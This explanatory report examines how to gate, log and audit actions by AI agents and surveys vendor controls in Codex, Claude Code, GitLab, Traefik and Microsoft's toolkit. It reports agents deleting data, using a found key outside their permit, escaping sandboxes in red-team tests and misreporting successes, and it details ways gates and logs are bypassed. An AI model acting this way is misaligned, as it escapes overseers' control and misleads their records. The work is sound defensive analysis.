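A scoped credential is itself a gate, applied at the target. It is hard to bypass because it limits an agent whatever route its requests take, so a separate gate may seem unnecessary. A narrow token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

However, some harmful actions need no credential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a signer that approves and records every call that requires a key. For local actions such as file edits, the signer has to rely on reports from the harness, and it labels those records as harness-reported. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes the kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues tested, lists the ways an agent can take such an action. The agent can call a tool directly, write a script and run it later, or hide the effect in a supporting file that a harmless-looking command loads.

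Checking a credential also doesn't show whether a permitted action is a good idea. He and Yu point out that a well-formed, fully authorised call can still be catastrophic. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu and colleagues show that if a system refuses everything outside the declared permissions, the remaining unauthorised actions are those that the permissions allow but the owner didn't mean to allow. Narrower permissions leave fewer of these actions, but Wu and colleagues don't claim that they eliminate them.

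Sometimes the right permission depends on what the agent has just read. *Sapien* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs permission to list transactions and to send money, which together let it send any amount to anyone. Limiting the payee in advance doesn't work, because nobody knows who the payee is until the agent has listed the transactions. Sapien's gate stores the results of earlier calls, so it can allow a payment only if the payee and the amount both appear in last week's transactions. Many gates are much cruder. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all restrict which tools an agent can use but by default never check the arguments it passes to them.

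### What the gate's own log leaves out

OpenKedge illustrates the second step well because it states its guarantee mathematically. Let *E* be the set of events in the log, and let Exec(*C*) be the events that an approved contract *C* can produce. The first invariant, E ⊆ ⋃ Exec(C), means that every event in the log comes from an approved contract. He and Yu conclude that the system can reach only authorised states.

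The "state" in that conclusion is S = f(E), a description computed from the log. Suppose an administrator shuts down a server through AWS's web console. No contract covers this, and the log rejects any outcome without a contract, so *E* doesn't change. The invariant still holds, but the computed state wrongly lists the server as running. The invariant limits what can enter the log. It would limit changes to the real system only if every change had to enter the log.

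AWS CloudTrail, the cloud provider's own log, records calls to AWS services whichever program makes them, and an agent with a narrow credential can't edit it. It is an excellent source for the third step, and a company that has it may not need another sensor for those services. However, it doesn't cover an email sent through a different company, and it can't stop an agent's actions.

The provider's log also leaves out the decision to allow or refuse an action. *Faramesh* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably work out from execution logs alone whether an action was authorised. If Omar approves one deletion and the agent carries out another with a token it found in a file, the log entries for the two deletions may look alike. Requests that the gate refuses never reach the provider, so its log doesn't include them. A logged action may also be impossible to reconstruct. *Auditable Agents* (2026)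 gives the example of an entry that records an agent's database call but not the query or the result.

### Is undoing enough, and who needs the record?

The fourth step is weakest for changes that people can undo. If every deletion has a waiting period and someone is watching, monitoring alone may be enough, and a gate only adds delay. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, accepts this and puts reversible changes into a buffer that can roll them back, while requiring a decision before irreversible ones, such as emails and payments.

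A signed log from the agent is not a sufficient record by itself, though an operator might argue against the fifth step that it is. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep their own log. All three logs match for one email. For another, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in its own chat window and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the approval server's log has no matching approval. If the approval server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

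The other emails are harder to judge. The server lost its log for the hour when one was delivered, so an auditor can't tell whether anyone approved that email and shouldn't report a violation. The agent's signed log passes every check, but it lists three emails and the gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have sent it from the same account. To prove that every email was approved, an auditor must match each delivery with an approval, though one proven exception is enough to disprove it.

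A small team accountable to no one else could manage without evidence that would satisfy an auditor, but it would still need a list of permitted actions to identify unauthorized ones.

### Reconciling changes with permits

*Reconciliation* compares the changes seen in a system with the permissions recorded for them. In Metere's exact test, every observed change must match one record of an approved and executed action, and every such record must match one change. The test compares each operation and its target, and counts repetitions.

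Suppose the shop's database log records 1,000 changes in a day. The gate issued 990 permits, and 985 of them match a change. That leaves 1,000 − 985 = 15 changes without a permit and 990 − 985 = 5 permits without a matching change. Comparing only the totals would suggest a gap of ten, because the five unmatched permits would offset five of the unpermitted changes.

An investigation might explain the 15 changes like this:

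| Changes | Explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A nightly billing script doesn't use the gate | Give it its own credential and list the changes it should make |
| 3 | An engineer fixed a fault by hand | Confirm this with the engineer and record the approval as late |
| 2 | Two permitted requests each ran twice | Reverse the extra changes and make repeated requests harmless |
| 1 | The gate issued the permit just before midnight | Match it with yesterday's permits |
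| 1 | A permitted command changed the wrong table | Restore the table and find the fault |
| 1 | The agent's script used a password it found in a file | Stop the agent, cancel the password and search for other uses |

The five permits need explanations too:

| Permits | Explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The command changed the wrong table, as above | Link the permit to that incident |
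| 1 | The agent crashed before sending the command | Cancel the permit so that nobody can use it later |
| 1 | The database rejected the command | Record the failure |
| 1 | The request is still waiting in a queue | Mark the outcome unknown, check again and issue no replacement yet |
| 1 | The change happened, but logging was off for that table | Turn logging on and look for other missing changes |

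Most of these explanations are harmless, but the shop can't know that without investigating. It should start with changes made under the agent's credential, or any credential the agent could reach, and treat each one as a bypass until someone explains it. A permit without an effect can also be serious, because it may mean that there is a record of work that never happened, or that the monitoring has a blind spot that hides other changes too.

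Partial failures can cause false mismatches in the comparison. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) describes a command that changes something and then fails. The comparison leaves out the command's record because the log marks it as failed, so the change appears to have no permit. Matching changes to permits is easier if the harness sends the permit's number with each request and the target stores it.

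The 985 matches don't prove that all 985 changes were right. If the gate permits a $90 refund and the agent pays the same customer $900, the operation and the target still match. An agent that only reads and leaks data may leave no change to compare.

Metere, whose company develops the software under test, reports no missed faults and no false alarms in 27,000 simulated runs. This is weak evidence, because the planted faults were exactly the mismatches the comparison is defined to find, and the simulation had a full list of changes. Dai and colleagues ran a better test, comparing harness records with an outside ledger in both directions, using rules they had fixed before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented entries flagged none of 84 clean records. In an earlier set, an AI reader with only the harness's record flagged 49% of altered copies and 5%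 of clean ones.

The hardest case tested shows why the position of the outside source matters. A harness was set up to report a failed software test as passed, both in its own record and to the model. The ledger of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result. A separate record of the processes that had run exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

### Record the intention, act, record the outcome

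A crash in the middle of a change can also leave a permit without a known effect. Databases handle crashes with *write-ahead logging*, which *LogAct* (2026) applies to agents: the system writes down what it is about to change before it changes anything. For an agent, the gate first records the intention, the harness then carries out the action, and finally it records the outcome. What a restarted system finds depends on when it crashed:

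| Time of the crash | In the log | In the target | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recording the intention | Nothing | No change | Start again |
| Between the intention and the action | Intention only | No change | Check the target, then ask for a new permit |
| Between the action and the outcome | Intention only | Changed | Check the target, then record the outcome |
| After recording the outcome | Intention and outcome | Changed | Ignore any repeat of the request |

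The log looks the same in the two middle rows, so the only way to tell whether the action happened is to check the target. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that sends the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating" in both cases. Better software can't remove this uncertainty from the log alone. *L3M* (2026) explains that changing the world and recording the result are two operations, and a crash can always fall between them. Recording only after acting would be worse, because the same crash would leave a change with no trace in the log.

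In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at several of these points. When the crash came after the action but before its completion was recorded, a version that checked the target after restarting resolved all 100 cases. A version that kept the log but skipped the check resolved none of them, although it never repeated an action. The tests reused 24 constructed cases and a target Xu built, so they confirm the mechanism but don't show how often real systems recover.

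Checking the target can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a payment request times out because it is stuck in a queue. The agent looks for the payment, finds nothing and sends another request, and then both go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services with faults like this. Leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply had been lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. Li also proves that checking can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take to arrive.

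The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent sends with a request and reuses if it retries. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once. When Li offered keys for every change, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. A permit's number could serve as the key, which would also simplify reconciliation. The agents' own reports are little help in finding duplicates, since the agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

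### When the log is down

If the gate can't record an action the agent intends to take, it has to either stop the agent or let it act without a record. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends refusing state-changing actions when the log or the policy engine fails. This is the right default for deletions and payments. If the agent could keep acting when the log failed, anyone able to fill the log's disk, possibly including the agent, could make actions go unrecorded.

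Stopping also has drawbacks. In Xu's tests, the full system refused to mark an action as complete without its evidence, and when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The system wrote this evidence after acting, so the refusal came too late to prevent the change. To prevent unrecorded actions, the gate must require a record of the intended action before allowing it. The full system also ran at about a seventh of the speed of one with no safeguards. On Linux it still ran about 42 operations a second, which is plenty for most agents.

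Stopping an agent when the main log fails can be more dangerous than letting it continue, for example if it is shutting out an intruder or has moved only half of a shop's customers to a new server. The owner can prepare by listing a few emergency actions that the agent may take while the log is down. The harness would keep temporary records on another machine, and the shop would compare them with the target's log afterwards. Xu argues that software should make the choice between stopping and continuing explicit. The owner should make that choice before the log fails, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

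### When permitted steps add up to harm

All three controls can work on every action and still miss a harmful sequence. Suppose the shop's agent may refund up to $100 without asking. It issues 50 refunds of $99 to the same customer, or $4,950 in total. Every refund has a permit, matches a change in the database and appears in the log. To stop this, the gate must keep a running total of refunds. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* lists other harms that build up this way, such as gradually leaking data or weakening security settings.

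*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes several gates that check the order of calls or follow data from one call to the next. These gates usually keep their records for only one task. *Safety Does Not Compose*, by Wu and colleagues, examines agents that run in a long loop of finding a task, doing it and saving notes. Ordinary safeguards reset when a new task starts, but an attacker's earlier work remains in the agent's notes and task list.

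Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard that works only most of the time. For example, an agent that respects a freeze in 99.9% of its calls can still break it if it makes enough of them. But Wu and colleagues point out that a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time. An attacker would do better to exploit information that the safeguard does not retain.

Their system, LoopHarness, surrounds the ordinary safeguards and keeps its own state from task to task. They tested it with five kinds of attack, each in 200 simulated runs of ten tasks. No single action looked suspicious in any of them. The last column shows how often each attack succeeded after they removed the component designed to stop it:

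| What the system must keep | Attack if it doesn't | Success without the component |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, and the date of each approval | Resubmit refused work with an approval older than the refusal | 97.5% |
| Proof that saved notes are unchanged | Edit the notes after a crash | 96.0% |
| What the tools actually did | Report a false outcome | 97.5% |
| Earlier signs of an attack | Wait, then request a risky action | 97.0% |
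| Which tasks are finished | Submit a finished task again | 97.0% |

With all five LoopHarness components, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of runs, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the other systems tested. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks, about as many as an agent with no safeguards.

Many systems let a risk score fade so that one false alarm doesn't restrict an agent forever, but an attacker can exploit this by waiting. Suppose a warning sets the score to 0.8, the gate blocks risky actions at 0.5 or above, and the score shrinks by 30% after each quiet task. The score falls to 0.56 after one task and 0.392 after two, so the attacker needs to wait for only two tasks. In the test, this fading score stopped every attack after one quiet task, but 97% succeeded after two. LoopHarness instead stops the score from fading once the agent or an attacker has broken a definite rule,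 for example by resubmitting refused work.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most *B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/δ, however long the loop runs. Here *B* is the number of rule-breaking or suspicious irreversible actions that halts the loop, *m* is the most irreversible actions possible in one round, and δ is the lowest chance that a checker catches a round whose unauthorised actions pass the rules. With *B* = 5, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 5 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 10. The weak point is δ, which they assume and don't measure directly. If an attacker found a kind of action that the checker never catches, δ would be zero and the limit would no longer exist.

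The 0.1% figure also needs caution. The researchers designed each attack to target one component, and the comparison systems mostly lacked the information needed to detect it. They ran a separate test on tasks not used for tuning, where each attack left some evidence within a single task. In that test, ordinary safeguards already held the attacks' success rate to 6.2%, and LoopHarness reduced it to zero.

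LoopHarness's long memory also lets an attacker stop the agent. In runs where the attacker's only aim was to trigger the permanent warning, LoopHarness never completed all of its tasks, because the tested version could not clear the warning. Wu and colleagues suggest an authenticated clearance that covers only a specific task. A person could give it after checking what happened, and the gate should record it like any other approval.

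## Agent platforms that have built in these controls

LoopHarness and most of the other systems described so far are research prototypes. A company that wants these controls today mostly depends on what its agent's vendor has built in. The vendors list similar features, but their products differ in who can switch the gate off, which program writes the log, and how much works by default. The command that deleted Jason Lemkin's data, `npm run db:push`, is a good test case because developers run it routinely and nothing in its name suggests danger.

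### The sandbox in Codex

Codex's approval gate is on by default. On a developer's machine, the operating system confines the agent's commands to a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can by default write only to the project's folder and temporary folders, and have no network access. Codex must get approval before it runs a command that needs more access. `npm run db:push` has to connect to a database, so it would normally have required approval, although the prompt might not have shown that the command could drop tables.

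The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so a script written by the agent gets no more access than the agent's other commands. This closes the gap that AEGIS leaves for `python cleanup.py`.

Codex edits and deletes files inside the project's folder without asking. It makes the `.git` folder read-only because that folder holds the project's saved history. A bad command can therefore destroy work the developer has not yet saved to Git, but not the versions already saved there. Codex recommends this mode only for folders under version control, and suggests a read-only mode for other folders.

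The sandbox also protects some of the evidence. Codex can save session transcripts in its settings folder, normally `.codex` in the developer's home directory, and sandboxed commands can't write there. Codex keeps that folder read-only even if the developer opens the whole home directory as the project. This solves much of the problem of keeping a harness log in the agent's own account, but the protection doesn't apply to commands that run outside the sandbox.

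For MCP tools, Codex relies partly on labels that the tools' developers supply. It always asks for approval before calling a tool labeled "destructive", even if the tool is also labeled read-only. A tool whose only label is a false read-only one could presumably still run without a prompt.

Codex can also run in containers on OpenAI's servers. A setup phase installs the software the project needs, and can use the network and any passwords the customer has stored for it. Codex removes those passwords before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the customer has allowed internet access. The agent could still find a key left in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, but it could not use the key to delete anything while offline.

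A user can remove both the sandbox and the approvals with one flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. Using `--ask-for-approval never` instead stops the prompts but keeps the sandbox, which still limits what the agent can do. This is much safer for someone who is tired of prompts. The company's administrator controls whether developers may use either flag.

### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

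OpenAI (2026) published parts of its own setup in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* on 8 May. The settings are spread over three files:

| Control | OpenAI's published setting | File |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Read-only, or writing to the workspace; full access is not an option | `requirements.toml` |
| Web search | Stored copies of pages only | `requirements.toml` |
| Network | Allow OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, block `pastebin.com` | `requirements.toml` |
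| Command rules | Let certain read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval | `default.rules` |
| Approvals | Auto-review answers requests in place of the user | `config.toml` |
| Login | Only through the company's ChatGPT workspace | `config.toml` |
| Log export | On, including the text of prompts | `config.toml` |

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, users can't override settings in the *requirements* file. They can change managed defaults during a session, but Codex restores these the next time it starts. The sandbox is a requirement, so OpenAI's staff can't switch it off. The rule always allowing `codex exec --yolo`, which Trębacz and colleagues found in one OpenAI settings file, should have no effect on a machine with this requirement.

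In the published example, log export is not a requirement, so a developer could presumably turn it off for a session unless OpenAI locks it in some other way.

Under the network policy, Codex can reach the listed domains freely, can't reach the blocked one, and needs approval for any other domain. A request to a hosting company's API, like the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, would have needed approval unless someone had already added that company to the allowed list. An attacker who controls a domain can get around the check by changing the address behind the domain's name before Codex connects. OpenAI says Codex reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises companies that face such attackers to enforce the limits at a lower layer too.

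One of the command rules shows how hard it is to define a harmless read. It lets Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` without approval to inspect servers managed by Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The rule matches the beginning of a command, so by itself it also allows `kubectl get secret`, which can print stored passwords if the developer's account has access to them. OpenAI may have an unpublished, stricter rule for that case. Without one, the network policy would have to stop Codex from sending the passwords out.

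Auto-review fails safely. If the reviewer crashes, returns an answer that Codex can't read or runs out of time, the action does not run.

### What Codex records

Codex can export a log through OpenTelemetry, but not by default. OpenAI stated this in its documentation in May 2026 and repeated it in June. HKU SPACE's *Build visibility for Codex on Amazon Bedrock with OpenTelemetry and Amazon CloudWatch* (2026), a repost of an AWS guide from August, still describes export as opt-in.

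When event export is on, Codex sends an event for every approval decision and every tool result. Approval events record whether the decision came from a setting or from the user. Codex also sends an event whenever its network proxy allows or refuses a connection. It omits user prompts by default because they can contain source code and other sensitive data. If the log shows that the agent deleted a table, an investigator cannot tell without the prompt whether anyone asked it to.

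The telemetry Codex exports has depended on how people start it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*, reported in March that version 0.117.0 sent no metrics from `codex exec`, the command for running Codex without a person present, and that support was also incomplete when another program used Codex as an MCP server. Later versions may have fixed this. Metrics record only counts and durations, so a missing metric harms an investigation less than a missing log entry. But metrics can show a sudden jump in tool calls, which is a useful warning during an automated run, when nobody is watching the screen.

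The AWS guide relies on those metrics. In its design, Codex sends them to a small program on the developer's machine, which adds the developer's identity and forwards them to Amazon's monitoring service. A company could tell from the metrics that an agent had made 4,000 tool calls in an afternoon, but would need the log to find out what the calls did.

The default network setting can also block the export. According to OpenAI's documentation, the command-line version can't send logs to the company's collector, the program that gathers them, if it runs with network access turned off. A team that turns export on therefore has to permit a connection to the collector. Codex sends events in batches and sends the remainder when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the last few events.

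In its own setup, OpenAI sends the log to a collector on the same machine. The published network settings also let sandboxed commands connect to programs on that machine, so a command with network access could presumably send false entries to the collector. It could not remove true entries that the collector had already forwarded. Customers on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans also have a log of Codex activity on OpenAI's compliance platform, away from the developer's laptop.

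OpenAI combines the Codex log with alerts from a more independent source, an *endpoint security tool* that monitors the programs on an employee's computer and flags unusual behaviour. Suppose the tool reports that Codex started a script that read a file of passwords. The alert doesn't depend on the agent's own account, but it doesn't show why Codex ran the script. An AI triage agent then checks the Codex log for the session's original request, tool calls and results, approvals and any network refusals. It passes its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation.

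This is a practical way to address the semantic gap that AgentSight tries to close. It sensibly relies on the independent source for alerts and uses the harness's log to explain them. But an action that the endpoint tool doesn't flag never reaches the triage agent. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the triage agent is right, and METR found that an AI reader often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

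### Claude Code and its administrator settings

Claude Code's default gate is a classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes how three companies use auto mode and which limits they add. Users can also approve each action by hand, bypass permissions altogether, or choose "accept edits", a mode meant mainly for letting file edits through.

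The companies add their own controls to the classifier. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright, such as recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Gusto, a software company, sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that runs its own checks. One Gusto engineer also switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each call himself.

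Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the gate works. Gusto found that auto mode had denied something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were right. All three companies found some actions that they would not leave to a model's judgement, and that agreement is more informative.

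An administrator can enforce such decisions for everyone. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* states that managed settings override user, project and command-line settings, except for a few security settings where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. iagodantasf's unofficial notes, *Managed / Enterprise Policy Settings*, state that a managed denial holds even when the user has bypassed permissions or Claude Code runs in an automated job. An administrator could deny `npm run db:push` this way, but the denial would match the command's text, so a script that made the same change under another name might still get through.

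Administrators can also prevent users from setting their own permission rules. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, that leaves only the administrator's rules in force. It would cancel the broad "always allow" rules that many Claude Code users have written, along with any extra denials that careful developers had added.

How reliably these settings are enforced depends on how the company delivers them. It can place a file in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, where an ordinary user account normally can't write, or it can send the settings from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, as it stood in April 2026, calls the second method a client-side control. If a user edits the stored copy, Claude Code applies the edited version at startup and uses it until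 it next fetches the correct one. If the user deletes the copy, the settings aren't enforced for a short period. If Anthropic's server is unreachable and no copy exists, Claude Code runs without the managed settings until it can fetch them.

That is the opposite of a fail-safe default. It may be acceptable for a company that only worries about careless staff. But an agent running outside a sandbox under the developer's account may be able to edit the same file, so a company worried about the agent should prefer the file in the system folder.

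Claude Code also exports telemetry through OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, traces that link each prompt to the tool calls it led to are in beta and off by default. Enabling them requires setting two variables and choosing where to send the data. Even when an administrator turns on export centrally, a developer's own setting can still disable one kind of data or print it on the developer's screen instead of sending it, so Anthropic tells administrators to lock the choice of exporter too. When the administrator supplies credentials for the collector, Claude Code removes any destination the developer has set, so that the credentials can't be sent to an unknown server.

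### GitLab's rules and their gaps

Codex and Claude Code apply most of their rules on the developer's machine. GitLab, a service where companies store code, review changes and run automated jobs, can use its servers to control what its own agents, called GitLab Duo, may do. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that sorts tools into those that read, write and delete. The owner of a *group*, a collection of projects, can set each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". Denied tools are hidden from the agent. Individual projects can tighten the group's rules but not loosen them, and if GitLab can't determine which rules apply, the agent gets no tools.

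The documentation is less clear about the defaults. According to one passage, tools that write or delete always require approval, but according to another, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "always allow". An owner can avoid this ambiguity by setting the rules explicitly.

A bigger problem is that the rules don't cover all *flows*, GitLab's term for multi-step agent tasks. In June 2026 the documentation said that the rules covered chat, code editors and flows, but a July copy of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* corrected this. When a flow runs on a *runner*, a machine that carries out automated jobs, the runner's own permissions apply instead. The rules therefore don't cover two of GitLab's main agents, one that writes code and one that reviews it.

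The rules also have a gap for sessions on developers' machines. As of 4 December 2026, GitLab's *[FF] `duo_workflow_local_tool_governance`*, a public planning document, described a switch that enforces the rules in code editors, the command line and chat. The switch was off by default, and those sessions "stay ungoverned" until it is turned on. GitLab had turned it on for three test groups and planned to do so next for its own staff, then for customers. Until then, the rules apparently cover little beyond browser sessions.

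Once the switch is on, the server's decision replaces whatever the developer's program has approved in advance, so a developer can no longer avoid a rule by changing local settings. Before turning it on, GitLab's engineers had to fix several faults in the gate:

- The developer's program could state what kind of session it was running, and so influence which set of rules applied.
- An error while looking up the rules removed the administrator's denials instead of blocking the agent, contrary to the documented principle.
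- A permission token was not tied to one session, so someone could take a permissive token and use it in a session with stricter rules.

GitLab marks all three as fixed. One fault remained open on 4 December: the session's stored record could still automatically approve a tool even if the administrator had chosen "always ask". These are the same weaknesses that He and Yu, and Kodathala and colleagues, describe in other gates. GitLab deserves credit for listing them publicly, but they also show that a gate may not work as the vendor's documentation describes.

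GitLab's audit log is better placed than its gate. The AI Gateway, a server that agent sessions pass through, generates the events, so an agent on a developer's laptop can't easily keep itself out of the log. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types of event, including the start and end of a session, messages to the model and its replies, and each use of a tool. By default, each event names both the service account the agent used and the person who started the session.

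But the log may be empty. In *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn’t Prove the Change*, Lee (2026) pointed out that GitLab's audit storage is off by default and that agents from other companies appear only after setup. Lee sells a competing product, but GitLab's own pages confirm both points. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, an owner or security manager has to enable storage before GitLab writes any session data to its database. A group can lock storage on, so that no project can disable it, or lock it off. A company that runs its own AI Gateway must also set a variable there, or the dashboard records nothing. For some flows, GitLab keeps only details such as timing and tool names, not prompts or results.

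GitLab can also stream events to an outside system, even with storage off, but an administrator has to enable this too. GitLab's *One vulnerability view* (2026), which announced streaming in June, promised a record of every action an agent takes. GitLab's checklist, *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), advises customers to turn streaming on before they expand beyond a pilot. It also recommends that unattended agents have either a tool approval before they act or an audit trail that a person can inspect immediately afterwards. Tool approvals don't apply on runners, so a customer who hasn't turned on storage or streaming may have neither safeguard there.

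The evidence is weaker for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. GitLab's *AI Governance*, which announced a new dashboard on 20 October 2026, explains that each developer must run a setup command on their machine. A developer who never runs it does not appear on the dashboard. For Claude Code, the command installs hooks, small scripts that the agent's harness runs at set moments. For Cursor and Codex, it adds a background job that sends the sessions to GitLab every 30 minutes. Because all of this runs on the developer's machine, the developer can presumably remove it, and an agent outside a sandbox might be able to edit up to half an hour of records before the job sends them.

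The dashboard also lets an auditor download what GitLab calls an immutable copy of a Duo session. The announcement mentions no signature, hash or outside checkpoint that would let the auditor confirm that the copy hasn't been altered. Lee also points out that a session log can show an agent starting a test while a separate system holds the result and a third records what reached production. Someone still has to establish that all three records describe the same change.

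### Traefik's gateway with outside witnesses

A company that uses agents from several vendors could put its own gateway in front of the agents' tools. Traefik Labs, which makes gateway software, has announced one called the Sovereign Trust Plane and plans to make it generally available by 30 September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*.

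Suppose the shop's support agent tries to issue a refund. The gateway first exchanges credentials with the company's identity provider, the system that manages its logins, to get access to the payment service. The new credential names both the agent and the employee it acts for, so the company can give the agent fewer rights than the employee has. The gateway then sends the request to the company's policy engine and forwards it only if the engine approves. The gateway can check again when the tool calls the payment system. This second check matters because a vaguely named tool may turn a harmless-looking call into a $900 payment.

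The gateway records each approval and refusal, along with the policy behind it and the person and agent involved. It keeps this record separate from ordinary debugging data and doesn't sample it, so every decision should be there. It adds fingerprints of this record to a transparency log, whose checkpoints go to separately run witnesses. The shop could ask its auditor to run a witness.

Of the five platforms, only Traefik announced an outside check of this kind. It provides a copy of the latest hash that the log's owner can't change, which AEGIS lacks. The check offers no protection if the same administrator runs both the gateway and the witness.

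Traefik's gateway covers traffic to models, tools and APIs. `npm run db:push` opens its own connection to the database, so it would normally bypass both the gate and the log unless the company had blocked every other route. The log can show that the gateway permitted a refund, but the shop needs the payment system's own records to show that the money moved. Traefik says it has confirmed that the product works with two login systems, Okta and Janssen, and two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cerbos. These compatibility tests don't show how well the gateway would withstand an attack.

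### Microsoft's toolkit for people who build agents

Microsoft offers components rather than a finished service. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), published on 2 April, announced free, open-source code for controlling agents while they run. According to Microsoft's developer blog, the company's Agent Framework builds and runs the agents, and the toolkit enforces policies, manages the agents' identities, isolates their code and handles auditing.

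*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, describes the toolkit as *middleware*, code that sits between an agent and its tools. It intercepts each tool call, resource use and message between agents, and checks it against written policies before it goes ahead. Evaluating a single rule takes a median of 0.012 milliseconds, so speed isn't a reason to leave the toolkit out. It comes with more than 13,000 tests. Tests like these can confirm that the software follows its specification, but they provide little evidence about routes the specification doesn't mention.

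The developer who builds the agent decides what the toolkit controls. The toolkit does nothing until the developer installs it and writes policies, and the developer can also remove it. A policy could stop `npm run db:push` if the agent's shell tool goes through the middleware and someone has thought of that command. Middleware inside the agent's own program can also be bypassed in the ways Toyoda and colleagues list for harness gates, and a log written there has the same weaknesses as any harness log. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes a stronger arrangement on Microsoft's cloud, where the toolkit can run as a *sidecar*, a separate container next to the agent's.

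The toolkit was still changing in September 2026. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises companies not to depend on the toolkit in production until its packages are stable and Microsoft has handed the project to an independent foundation, as it has promised. The assessment also refers to findings from *red-team* tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and tells users to assume that the findings apply to their own version until they have checked. Rubinlake expects most teams to have more trouble deciding who owns the policy files than running the software that enforces them.

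### What outsiders have tested

Most of what is known about these platforms comes from the companies that make them. Outside tests have mostly examined the reviewer models in Codex and Claude Code, and Anthropic commissioned one of the main tests. Much less is known about whether administrator settings still work under attack, or whether the logs are complete.

Such tests are worth having. Lee reports that on 23 October 2026 OpenAI described deliberate attacks on copies of its own training and evaluation systems. Agents found ways out of their sandboxes, indirect routes to the internet and ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to reach. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses. Codex uses a different sandbox, but the designers of the sandboxes that failed presumably expected them to hold too.

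In the table, "documented" means that the vendor describes a feature as available, and "announced" that it has only presented the feature as coming.

| Platform | Gate | Monitoring outside the agent's control | Evidence log | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Documented. On by default; users can switch it off unless an administrator forbids it | Documented. Export is off by default | Documented. OpenAI keeps a copy for Enterprise and Edu customers | Reviewer tested with the sandbox; none known of the logs |
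| Claude Code | Documented. On by default; administrators can add denials that users can't remove | Documented. Traces are off by default, and developers can disable export unless it is locked | Documented only as exported telemetry | Classifier tested; none known of the administrator settings or logs |
| GitLab Duo | Documented, in beta. No effect on runners; off for most local sessions | Documented, in beta. A server writes the events; other vendors' agents need setup | Documented, in beta. Storage is off by default | None known |
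| Traefik's Sovereign Trust Plane | Announced. Covers only traffic through the gateway | Announced. Covers the same traffic | Announced, with a transparency log and outside witnesses | None known |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Documented. Needs a developer to install it and write policies | Documented. Independence depends on where the developer runs it | Documented as auditing; the developer has to set it up | Rubinlake mentions red-team findings |
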